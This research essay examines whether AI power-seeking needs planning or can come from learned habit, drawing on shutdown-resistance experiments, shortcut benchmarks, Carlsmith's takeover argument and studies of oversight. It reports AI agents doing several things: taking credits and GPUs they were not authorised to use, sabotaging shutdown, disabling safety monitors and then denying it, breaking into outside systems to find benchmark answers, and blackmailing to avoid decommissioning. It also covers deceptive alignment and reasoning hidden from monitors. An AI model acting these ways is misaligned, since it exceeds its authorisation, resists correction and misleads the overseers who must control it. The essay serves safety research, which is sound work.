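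Models look much less capable in Epoch AI's tests of everyday research. In October 2026, the group gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on tasks that needed judgment. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

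Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

A system that acts on learned intuition relies on its first attempts. These models were free to write down ten ideas, criticise each one and develop the best, but did not. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found something similar. In two runs, research agents dropped their most ambitious targets within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach. When their own reviews criticised the results, they added caveats and carried on. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of one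 budget unspent, although the agents had been encouraged to use it.

Ease of checking does not seem to fully explain the contrast with Navier–Stokes. A mathematician can confirm that a proof is correct, whereas nobody has a program that recognises a good research question, but agents have also struggled with a research problem where success could be measured. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's gains, even though they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Money may explain part of the contrast. The OpenAI effort cost several million dollars, by one of its researchers' estimates, and an idea in mathematics also costs far less to try than a training method,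 which needs a new experiment each time.

Byrnes claims that imitation can't carry AI far beyond human knowledge. The Navier–Stokes proof rules out the simplest version of this claim, that a model that began by predicting human text can never produce important knowledge that people don't have. It doesn't show that imitation was enough, because the model had almost certainly had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and the agents used an enormous amount of written reasoning and shared their results. Byrnes could accept the proof and say that these supplied the consequentialism. A defender of learned intuition could answer that searching through mathematical ideas is very different from wanting something, and that the system still needed a model whose first guesses were good enough to build on.

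Epoch's findings fit Byrnes's claim better, because he would expect imitators to mostly recombine existing ideas, as these models did. But the findings are weak evidence of a ceiling. Most human researchers also reuse existing ideas, and an employee can fail a task for many reasons unrelated to originality, such as a cluttered chart. The tests also used single agents with modest budgets, which is how people usually use them but not how OpenAI found its proof.

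A more direct test of Byrnes's position would be whether models can learn from their own discoveries. In his sealed box, they would have to build one new idea on another for centuries, with no people to supply methods or choose problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. In OpenAI's project, the agents built on one another's results for several days, but people chose the problem and decided when to pass ideas between the groups.

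## Whether power-seeking behaviour needs planning

Suppose an AI is six months into a machine-learning research project and needs more computing power than its developers gave it. It learns of graphics processors (GPUs) on a server it has no permission to use. In the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, the alignment researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott ask whether an AI that can finish such a project would also try to take the GPUs.

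MacDermott and Gillen agree that the project requires goals of some kind, because the AI has to choose an objective, divide it into parts, test ideas and revise its plans. But MacDermott thinks an AI could carry out research without pursuing success by every available means. It might know how to break into the server but never think of doing it. Gillen thinks the abilities that make the AI good at research would also lead it to the GPUs.

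### New obstacles and learned habits

Gillen argues that an AI that makes discoveries must have learned to do what researchers do when they are stuck, which is to notice that they lack something, work out where to find it, get it and use it. It must have learned this from thousands of varied problems, well enough to apply it to obstacles that nobody has met before. A shortage of computing power is one more obstacle, so the AI would look for sources, find the server, try several ways of getting access and look elsewhere if they all failed. In Gillen's view, this is no different from how it behaves during the rest of the project.

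MacDermott argues that networks store more useful computation as they improve, so an AI may get better at pursuing goals because its habits fit together better, without searching more. A chess program with excellent learned evaluations is far better at winning than one with crude hand-written evaluations, even if both use the same search. An AI might also be goal-directed in some activities and not in others. It could calculate its chess moves but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, regardless of their effect. Similarly, it could combine human research tactics in new ways without ever treating theft as a tactic.

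MacDermott adds that training can narrow the strategies an AI considers. If developers penalised the letter "g" in an AI's written reasoning, the AI would find synonyms, but it might also become less likely to use a technique called "graph aggregation". The penalty would then change what the AI does, even though avoiding "g" isn't one of its goals. Gillen accepts this but doubts that such a blind spot would last. Over six months, an AI that reads other people's research could notice that it never has certain kinds of ideas, and practise having them. A blind spot about GPUs would have to persist despite the same self-correction, while also making the project harder.

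Their main disagreement is about which behaviour is further from the AI's training. Gillen claims that in any genuinely new six-month project, more than ten steps would be less like the training data than taking the GPUs is. If $d$ is the distance from training, measured in a way that reflects how the AI generalises, the claim is

$$d(\text{taking the GPUs})<d(r_i)\quad\text{for more than ten research steps } r_i$$

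An AI that can generalise as far as the research steps should then be able to generalise as far as the GPUs. MacDermott had no refutation of this argument, but wanted an account of distance that didn't rely on intuition.

The inequality is plausible, but it is better evidence of what the AI *could* do than of what it *would* do. Most scientists could work out how to use a colleague's password, which is much easier than their research, but few do it, because they have also learned not to. Gillen's conclusion therefore depends on the further premise that an AI's problem-solving will generalise further than any restraint it has learned. MacDermott's position offers little protection if training rewarded the habit of getting past access restrictions, because then the AI wouldn't have to generalise far.

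### Three explanations of a power grab

When a real agent takes resources or interferes with its own shutdown, it may have worked out that doing so would be useful. If so, we would expect it to take power only when power helps. We would also expect it to find unfamiliar kinds of power, and to get better at this as its reasoning improves.

The agent may instead have copied power-seeking behaviour from human text, which contains many examples of people trying to stay alive and fictional machines refusing to be switched off. In that case, the behaviour should depend on how closely the situation resembles those examples, and developers should be able to change it by changing the pretraining text. It should also sometimes appear when the agent gains nothing from it.

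A third possibility is that training rewarded the agent so consistently for finishing tasks that it keeps going past limits it should respect. If so, we would expect it to seek power mostly when it is stuck, and to stop once the task is done. We would also expect it to seek power more often after reinforcement learning on tasks where pushing past obstacles was rewarded.

Power-seeking requires planning at the moment of action only if the agent seeks power because it has worked out that power would help. Such planning is hard to distinguish from a habit of finishing tasks, because both lead an agent to take what its work requires. The difference would be clearest when the agent meets a familiar obstacle but the usual way round it no longer helps. An agent that reasons about results would leave the obstacle alone, while an agent acting from habit would probably keep trying the usual way round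 it for a while.

There is direct evidence that models copy such behaviour from text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about aligned and misaligned AI, and found that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment. Copying might also explain why some models act to save other models from being shut down, which would rarely help with their own tasks. The University of California researchers who studied this suggested that the models may be following patterns in human data, since people protect their loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (reported in Fortune, 2026).

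Some cases are hard to classify. Tom's Hardware describes an agent that, during training, diverted GPUs to mining cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to and its task didn't require it. This looks like instrumental convergence because money is useful for almost any goal, but the agent had no evident use for it. The agent might have imitated what people do with spare GPUs, or stumbled on mining while trying out actions.

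### Shortcuts in ordinary work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how often agents take power in fairly realistic conditions. They gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can either scale down services and request an extension or take credits from another team. In another, which resembles Gillen's example, the agent has to submit a GPU training job before a deadline and could do so through a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it.

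Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. A program checked the state of files and services afterwards, so the main results don't depend on what the agents wrote about their motives. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The counts below follow from the total and the differences between versions that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

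| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with vague rules | 14 |
| Same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points. We would expect this both from agents that work out what is useful and from agents with a habit of finishing tasks. But agents declined the shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs where the official route was blocked, and usually left the task unfinished.

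Making the shortcut useless lowered the rate by 7.6 points, so the agents don't seem to take resources for their own sake, which counts against simple copying. But the agents had permission to use the shortcut in both versions, so the comparison shows that usefulness affects which tools they choose but doesn't show that it makes them disobey. For the same reason, 18 of the 86 cases weren't power-seeking in the sense of going beyond what anyone had authorised.

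Dramatic wording made almost no difference, which also seems to be evidence against copying. But agents completed 98.9% of tasks when the official route was open, so they had little reason to break the rules even when the stakes were high. A test combining critical stakes with a blocked route would have been more informative, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

The GPU task is one of four tasks that together account for only 13 of the 86 cases. These cases made up 1.4% of the four tasks' runs, compared with 10.1% for the other three tasks. So agents rarely took GPU time that wasn't theirs, even though there was a short, easily found way to do it. This is mild evidence for MacDermott's view. But Gillen's claim is about an AI capable of original research over six months, whereas these tasks were short and had an official route that usually worked.

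Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then had AI models review the 86 cases, and the models classified 83 as shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 78 of these, the agent's own text linked the shortcut to its assignment. In 74 it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the relevant rules. An agent that moves credits to keep a service online is planning, if its text reflects the real cause of the action. But these plans did not extend beyond the task, and the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

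In two runs of the budget task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 each tried the official steps and were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 explained that the transfer needed finance's approval, reported the shortfall and stopped. GPT-5.5 had evidently seen how to get the credits, so its restraint wasn't due to a failure to think of the transfer.

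Models vary a great deal in how often they take an option they have seen. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. In a small follow-up on the three tasks with the most cases, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the agents to report obstacles instead of breaking rules, stating the specific rule, and letting them complete the task by filing a report. We would expect the last change to work if the agents had a habit of finishing, because it gave them another way to finish. But the other two changes worked equally well, so the agents may only have needed to know which instruction mattered more.

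### Shutdown and unclear instructions

The same ambiguity affects the best-known experiments on shutdown. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that it could finish a set of maths problems, sometimes even after being told to let itself be shut down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined why this happens, mainly using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

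The agent has to keep requesting problems until there are none left, then submit all its answers. On its third request, it learns that its next request will shut the machine down, which would prevent it from submitting anything. The team counted a run as compliant only if the agent immediately made that next request. Gemini complied in 7% of runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the user had said in advance to allow a shutdown. It complied in all 1,000 runs when the user also said that this instruction took precedence over all others.

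Gemini also complied every time when the team said that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same under these conditions, in 500 runs each. This is strong evidence against a survival drive in this setting, because such a drive should be strongest when the model faces permanent deletion and should persist after the maths is finished. A habit of finishing tasks explains the results much better.

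Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs doesn't rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, 1,000 runs would produce no failures about 5% of the time, since $0.997^{1000}\approx0.05$. Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions didn't eliminate resistance, and the DeepMind team confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs. The models may also have treated the situation as a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

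A commenter objected that the models had recognised that shutdown would stop them from finishing, which is the reasoning that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The commenter added that a clear instruction overrode this reasoning without removing it, and that developers can't anticipate every harmful shortcut in a prompt. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. The experiment supports only the narrow kind, in which a model resists shutdown because shutdown would stop the task it has just been given. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself across tasks.

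The commenter answered that the narrow kind is dangerous enough. Each copy of an AI could get a different goal from its own prompt and still find that resources and survival would help. Together the copies would seek power consistently even without the lasting goals that the Preference Assumption describes. The researcher disagreed because people could put limits in the same prompt as the goal, such as an instruction never to do anything that the developers would object to if they understood it fully.

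The dispute then depends on whether broad instructions work as well as specific ones. In the DeepMind experiment, the successful instruction mentioned shutdown explicitly. The commenter predicted that a general statement, such as that the model's real goal is to obey the user's intent, wouldn't have been enough. The researcher agreed, on the grounds that the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. That explanation is reasonable, but agents will often face strange situations that their prompts don't mention.

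### Whether reinforcement learning makes it worse

If power-seeking comes from reasoning or from a rewarded habit, reinforcement learning could increase it. In 2025, He and colleagues created a set of questions called InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing reasoning models with other finished models is a crude test, because the models usually also differ in size, data and safety training. Alparslan and colleagues instead followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 stages of its training and found that its power-seeking answers rose and then fell.

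The model has 7 billion parameters, and the test has 76 items on subjects such as evading shutdown, hacking and deception. After learning from example answers, the model gave power-seeking answers to 19 items. The next stage, which trained it to prefer the better of two answers, raised the number to 29. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers came only after that, and during it the number peaked at 35 after 200 steps, then fell to 9 by the end.

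Ten of the sixteen additional power-seeking answers appeared before this reinforcement learning began. The later fall is larger and easier to distinguish from chance. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family also fell from 27 such answers before reinforcement learning to 17 at the end, but Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the stages in between.

The measurements have a serious weakness, because they may depend entirely on one model's judgement. GPT-4o judged which answers were power-seeking, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged them again as a check. The two agreed on 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. GPT-4o flagged 19 answers at the first stage and 9 at the last, and the judges disagreed about the same number each time. The average difference between their scores also equalled GPT-4o's average score at both stages. The simplest explanation is that Gemini flagged nothing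 at either stage, and the figures for the other stages look similar. If so, only GPT-4o's judgements show the rise and fall, and the judges agreed more at the end only because GPT-4o flagged fewer answers.

The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason for longer, so the later versions might have reached the limit before they proposed anything objectionable.

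Some of the study's prompts invite devious answers. In one, the model must organise a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the user asks about steps that people "may not immediately notice". A devious answer may be an attempt to do what the user seems to want. Even taken at face value, the study measures only power-seeking in what models say after reinforcement learning on maths and code. It can't show what happens when developers reward agents for long tasks on real computers, where agents could take over accounts and machines.

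### Erratic errors and persistent agents

A planner with a settled aim should give consistent answers to questions about power. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer. They also tested open-ended safety questions, and answers varied more on the questions that took more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time to a question about being disconnected, which we wouldn't expect from a model with a firm preference for survival.

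But deliberation itself does not appear to make models erratic. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share of error due to inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A larger budget can let a model catch more of its mistakes, even though unusually long reasoning on one question may be a sign that the model is confused.

Combining attempts makes a larger difference. If a system averages $E$ independent answers, its error becomes

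$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

Suppose the squared bias is 0.05 and the variance is 0.15, so that inconsistency accounts for 75% of the error. Averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.015 and inconsistency's share of the error to 23%. Most of the remaining error is bias, which is the same every time. Hägele and colleagues note that agents usually can't average their actions, because they can't reset the world between attempts. But agents could still compare many plans before acting on one.

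Their tasks also had objectives that matched what people wanted. They warn that if developers train a model on a poorly specified objective, consistent errors could come to dominate as the model gets more capable. Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks, regardless of how it finishes them, is one such objective.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, it noticed that a computing resource was missing and explored other machines without a good reason. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember made this model better behaved. At least some of the trouble therefore came from forgetting limits rather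 than deciding to override them.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened safety monitoring while doing routine coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One later denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. According to the Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company hasn't determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

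Over-persistence and evasion of monitoring predict different behaviour. An over-persistent agent should remove any component that gets in its way, safety-related or not. An agent that evades monitoring should target the monitor even when leaving it alone would be easier, especially if the agent has something to hide. The false denial looks more like evasion, but models also misreport their work just to make a good impression. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

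An over-persistent agent can do a lot of damage without having any goal beyond its task. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into the live systems of the AI company Hugging Face, combining several vulnerabilities to do so. It was looking for hidden answers to a benchmark to improve its score. Scientific American quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

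## How each step of the risk argument changes if intuition dominates

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument for an AI takeover into six premises, which makes it easier to see where planning matters. The premises are about what will happen by 2070, and each assumes that the ones before it are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which Carlsmith calls APS systems.
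2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause something like a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
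6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The probability of the whole argument is the product

$$P=\prod_{k=1}^{6}P(k\mid 1,\dots,k-1)$$

where each factor is the probability of premise $k$ if the earlier ones hold. Carlsmith gave the first premise about 65% and the whole argument about 5%, which leaves about 8% for the other five taken together. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Anything that halves one factor halves the total, so it matters a good deal which premises need a planner.

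### How much planning the argument requires

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. *Agentic planning* means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A planner has *strategic awareness* if those models represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a planner would be about as good as a person at judging what would happen if it had more computing power or if people tried to switch it off, and it would use those judgments in its plans.

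Carlsmith defines planning loosely, so that a system counts as a planner if it does something close enough to planning that we can predict its behaviour, at least sometimes, by treating it as a planner. It doesn't need an explicit objective function or constant goals, and it doesn't have to plan in all circumstances. It can also consist of parts that don't plan. In one of Carlsmith's examples, one program generates business plans, another predicts their earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. By this standard, MuZero is a planner, a thermostat isn't, and Carlsmith leaves AlphaStar as an open question.

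An AI that runs on learned intuition could therefore be an APS system, which makes the first premise easier to satisfy. But the same loose definition makes a later step harder to support. Carlsmith argues that we should expect an APS system to seek power if it pursues a bad objective in some circumstance, power would help, and the system is in a position to recognise this. For example, an AI might learn from a million purchases to handle a company's purchasing so well that treating it as a planner predicts nearly everything it does. Our success in predicting its orders would give us little reason to expect it to behave like a planner when it comes across an administrator's password.

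Carlsmith acknowledges the danger of using a weak concept of planning at one point in the argument and a strong one at another, and a footnote sketches a version that avoids the concept altogether. Suppose a system reliably brings about a certain outcome in many complex circumstances, and we should expect this behaviour to generalise to a new circumstance in which seeking power would bring about the same outcome. Then we should expect the system to seek power there. This version applies to intuition as well as planning, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on how the behaviour generalises. Carlsmith adds that the case is weaker if training selected against any power-seeking that developers could observe.

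The table compares three simplified cases. Real systems mix them.

| Step | Intuition dominates | Planning mainly in written reasoning | Planning internal and unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Strong on practised tasks, largely fixed after training | Strong on new tasks too, and grows with more reasoning | Limited by the network's depth, and hard to measure |
| Misaligned goals | Bad habits tied to particular contexts | Goals that last as long as the text or notes that hold them | A lasting hidden goal is possible |
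| Power-seeking | Mostly kinds that training rewarded or text described | New kinds possible, often with visible reasons | New kinds possible, without visible reasons |
| Concealment | Habits of hiding mistakes, but few long schemes | Long schemes possible, but difficult while they need readable text | Long schemes possible, with little outward sign |
| Scale of harm | Limited by the access people grant, but multiplied by copies and misuse | Can grow quickly with computing power, though people may see it coming | Potentially the largest, because the system may resist correction |

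### Capability

Carlsmith thinks planning is most useful in complex and novel environments that offer few chances for trial and error. If intuition dominates, we should expect AI to be very capable at tasks it can practice many times, such as programming and hacking, and weaker at tasks like directing a war. Such an AI could still meet the bar for advanced capability, which requires outperforming humans at only some powerful tasks. Carlsmith also warns against being too confident about which tasks need planning, because people have often wrongly predicted that AI would need the same abilities humans use. He would be substantially comforted if planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

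If intuition dominates, sudden leaps from added computation are less likely. A network's first response to a situation improves little once training ends, so developers can measure its quality before release. But the ability of a system that reasons in writing depends on how much computation its user pays for. A developer might test one agent for an hour, and a customer might then run thousands of them for days, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the tests could badly underestimate what the customer's system can do.

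Unseen planning falls somewhere between intuition and explicit planning. Researchers have found only short plans inside language models, but a more capable design that carried its activations from step to step, as the Sokoban networks do, could plan for longer without writing anything.

### Misaligned goals

An AI's behaviour can go wrong without any planning. Carlsmith describes a program that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, and learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another experiment, simulated creatures evolved to like trees, which hid them from predators. After reproductive age, they starved because they wouldn't leave the trees. If intuition dominates, failures like these remain, because they require only a habit that used to coincide with success.

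If intuition dominates, the claim that an AI will pursue one goal in every context loses the most support. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in a fictional dilemma about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A planner with a settled goal would have no reason to behave differently because of the name.

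Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned from human text. Its safety training had been mostly chat, but in these tests it had tools and a job to do. It apparently treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as fiction about AI often does. This explanation is reassuring because it doesn't require the model to have lasting goals, but it also shows how an AI that behaves well in familiar situations can revert to a harmful habit in an unfamiliar one.

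A goal in written reasoning can last as long as the text, or longer if the system saves notes for later use, but people can read and delete those notes. If the planning is unseen, a lasting goal could be stored in the weights. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence against such a goal, because the system could be deceptively aligned, behaving well in tests while keeping a different goal.

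### Power-seeking

Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and plans to send electricity only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This plan is harmful, but much less dangerous if the AI never considers plans for gaining power. Carlsmith calls training such a system "a delicate dance" because, when it plans, it has to keep overlooking something useful that it could notice.

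If intuition dominates, a system that doesn't search passes over almost every option, including most ways of gaining power. The exceptions are the options that training has already found. For example, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The agents learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked away ramps that were useful only to the seekers. The agents didn't need to plan to do this, and it isn't clear how much they did.

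An AI that plans in writing can work out for itself that power is useful. In the blackmail test, models often wrote that being decommissioned would end their ability to serve their assigned goal, so they had to prevent it. This is the argument for instrumental convergence, which the models spelled out before acting on it. After training that improved its behaviour, one model compared options more in its answer. It listed five, including blackmail, and chose to comply because the company had made a legitimate decision. So a system can become safer while searching more, if it judges the options by better standards.

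Real incidents also seem to involve narrow aims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Neither motivated reasoning nor this willingness requires a lasting wish for power. Motivated reasoning mixes habit and planning, because the system deliberates but leans towards what it was already inclined to do.

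Within the limits of its network's depth, an AI that planned internally could discover new ways to gain power just as well as one that planned in writing, but people would see only the result.

### Concealment

To carry out a long concealed scheme, an AI has to keep a goal for months, keep track of what people know, and behave well until it has a chance to act. Intuition could supply some of these skills. For example, if developers penalise the mistakes they notice, an AI may learn to hide its mistakes. But a habit that works 99% of the time fails about five times in 500, and an AI acting from habit, unlike one that plans, can't take extra care on the five occasions that would expose it. Long schemes are therefore much less likely if intuition dominates, although everyday deception could still be common.

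A scheme that needs many steps of reasoning is hard to hide as long as the AI has to write the steps down. This protects people less against each small part of the scheme, because the AI may be able to carry out a part without writing down its reasoning. If the AI can do all the planning internally, people lose this protection altogether.

### Scale of harm

Carlsmith's main reason for focusing on power-seeking is that other failures are easier to contain. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. An AI that isn't seeking power can do only as much harm as its existing access allows, and it won't resist when people take that access away. This argument works well for failures that unfold slowly, but it is less convincing when people have already given AI a great deal of control or when the harm is complete before anyone notices.

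Copies make this worse. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI meet the same unfamiliar situation, and each has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake. On average, 100 of them will make it. But if $N$ is the number of copies, $p$ is the chance of a mistake and $\rho$ is the correlation between the mistakes of any two copies, the number of mistakes has the standard deviation

$$\sigma=\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

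Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average 100 will fail, but the spread around that average depends on how correlated the failures are. If the copies fail independently, the standard deviation is about 10, so more than 150 failures would be very unlikely. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 315, and a day with several hundred failures becomes quite possible. If the copies always fail together, there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 fail that day. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors often vary between attempts, so real copies wouldn't all fail together. But their failures would probably be more correlated than those of people doing the same job, because the copies share every weight, while people differ in upbringing and experience.

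Speed adds to the problem. If each of the 10,000 copies takes one action a minute, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take 5,000 people. An intuitive system may also leave no readable deliberation for them to check.

Misuse doesn't require the AI to plan, because a person can supply the goal and the strategy. The computer worm Stuxnet had no goals, but it damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges because people chose the target and planned the attack. An AI with excellent intuition and no lasting aims could be an especially attractive tool, since it would have no aims that conflict with the user's. One person can direct only so many systems, which is less of a problem if the AI plans for itself. But Carlsmith's six premises concern only *unintended* power-seeking, so evidence that weakens them doesn't reduce the risk of misuse.

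Large harm can also happen when neither people nor AI are seeking power. Many companies might use the same model to manage loans, supplies or electricity, and its learned responses might be wrong for an unprecedented crisis. By then, people might depend on the model too much to switch it off quickly. Societies usually recover from disasters like this, so intuition seems to make permanent disempowerment less likely but to do little to prevent recoverable catastrophes.

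Written planning could cause harm on a larger scale, because more computing power can produce better plans. But it takes time and leaves text, which gives people some chance to intervene. Carlsmith's fifth premise is most plausible if the planning is unseen, since a system could then prepare for attempts to stop it before anyone knew it needed to be stopped.

### What oversight and testing can catch

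An AI's written reasoning is most informative when the AI couldn't do the task without writing it out. As models solve more problems internally, they leave less reasoning to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

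We can't tell from these findings whether the models have better intuition or plan more internally, so a decline in written reasoning isn't evidence for the intuition view. A model that stops writing out its reasoning could be moving toward the left of the table, where long schemes are less likely, or toward the right, where they are hardest to detect.

Training can also make the remaining text less trustworthy. If reward depends on the written reasoning, training may favour text that looks good over text that reveals what the model intends. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function while Anthropic was training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

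Researchers can partly make up for this by examining activations. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, Anthropic researchers found a small internal "workspace" of concepts that a model could put into words. This workspace carries multi-step reasoning and is distinct from more automatic processing. The digest also describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. In a pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the tool showed that the model was aware of being tested when it hadn't written this down. Researchers might eventually use such methods to distinguish internal planning from intuition in large models, but if they can see only part of a model's processing, they could miss the planning that matters most.

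Behavioural tests are more useful if intuition dominates. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the basic difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI to turn down catastrophic options, but they can't safely give it a real one to see what it does. Carlsmith proposes four steps:

1. Make sure the AI follows instructions where it has no real opportunity to go rogue.
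2. Make sure it isn't faking this good behaviour.
3. Study how its behaviour generalises until there is good reason to expect it to follow instructions in dangerous situations too.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue in those situations.

Faking good behaviour requires planning, so the second step is much easier with an AI that relies on intuition. Its behaviour in tests is fairly reliable evidence of its habits. Nearly all the difficulty is then in the third step. If one situation in 10,000 triggers a harmful habit, a thousand varied tests will miss it about 90% of the time ($0.9999^{1000}\approx0.90$), while an AI that handles a million situations will meet it about 100 times. Testers therefore need a wide range of realistic situations more than repeated trials of the same ones. If the AI plans in ways testers can't see, even a perfect range of tests can mislead them, because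 the AI may behave differently once it works out that a situation is real.

### Whether good habits carry over

If behaviour comes mostly from habit, developers might be able to make AI safe by training good habits. *Teaching Claude Why* provides some of the best evidence on whether this works. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do wrong in dilemmas very like those in their tests. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

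The researchers then used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%. But training on dilemmas so similar to the tests seemed to suppress the behaviour mainly in situations like the tests, and it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some training of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

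A different dataset worked better. In it, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. The AI has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on this data reduced misbehaviour in the tests about as much as the largest set of direct examples did, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and it also improved the results of the separate audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

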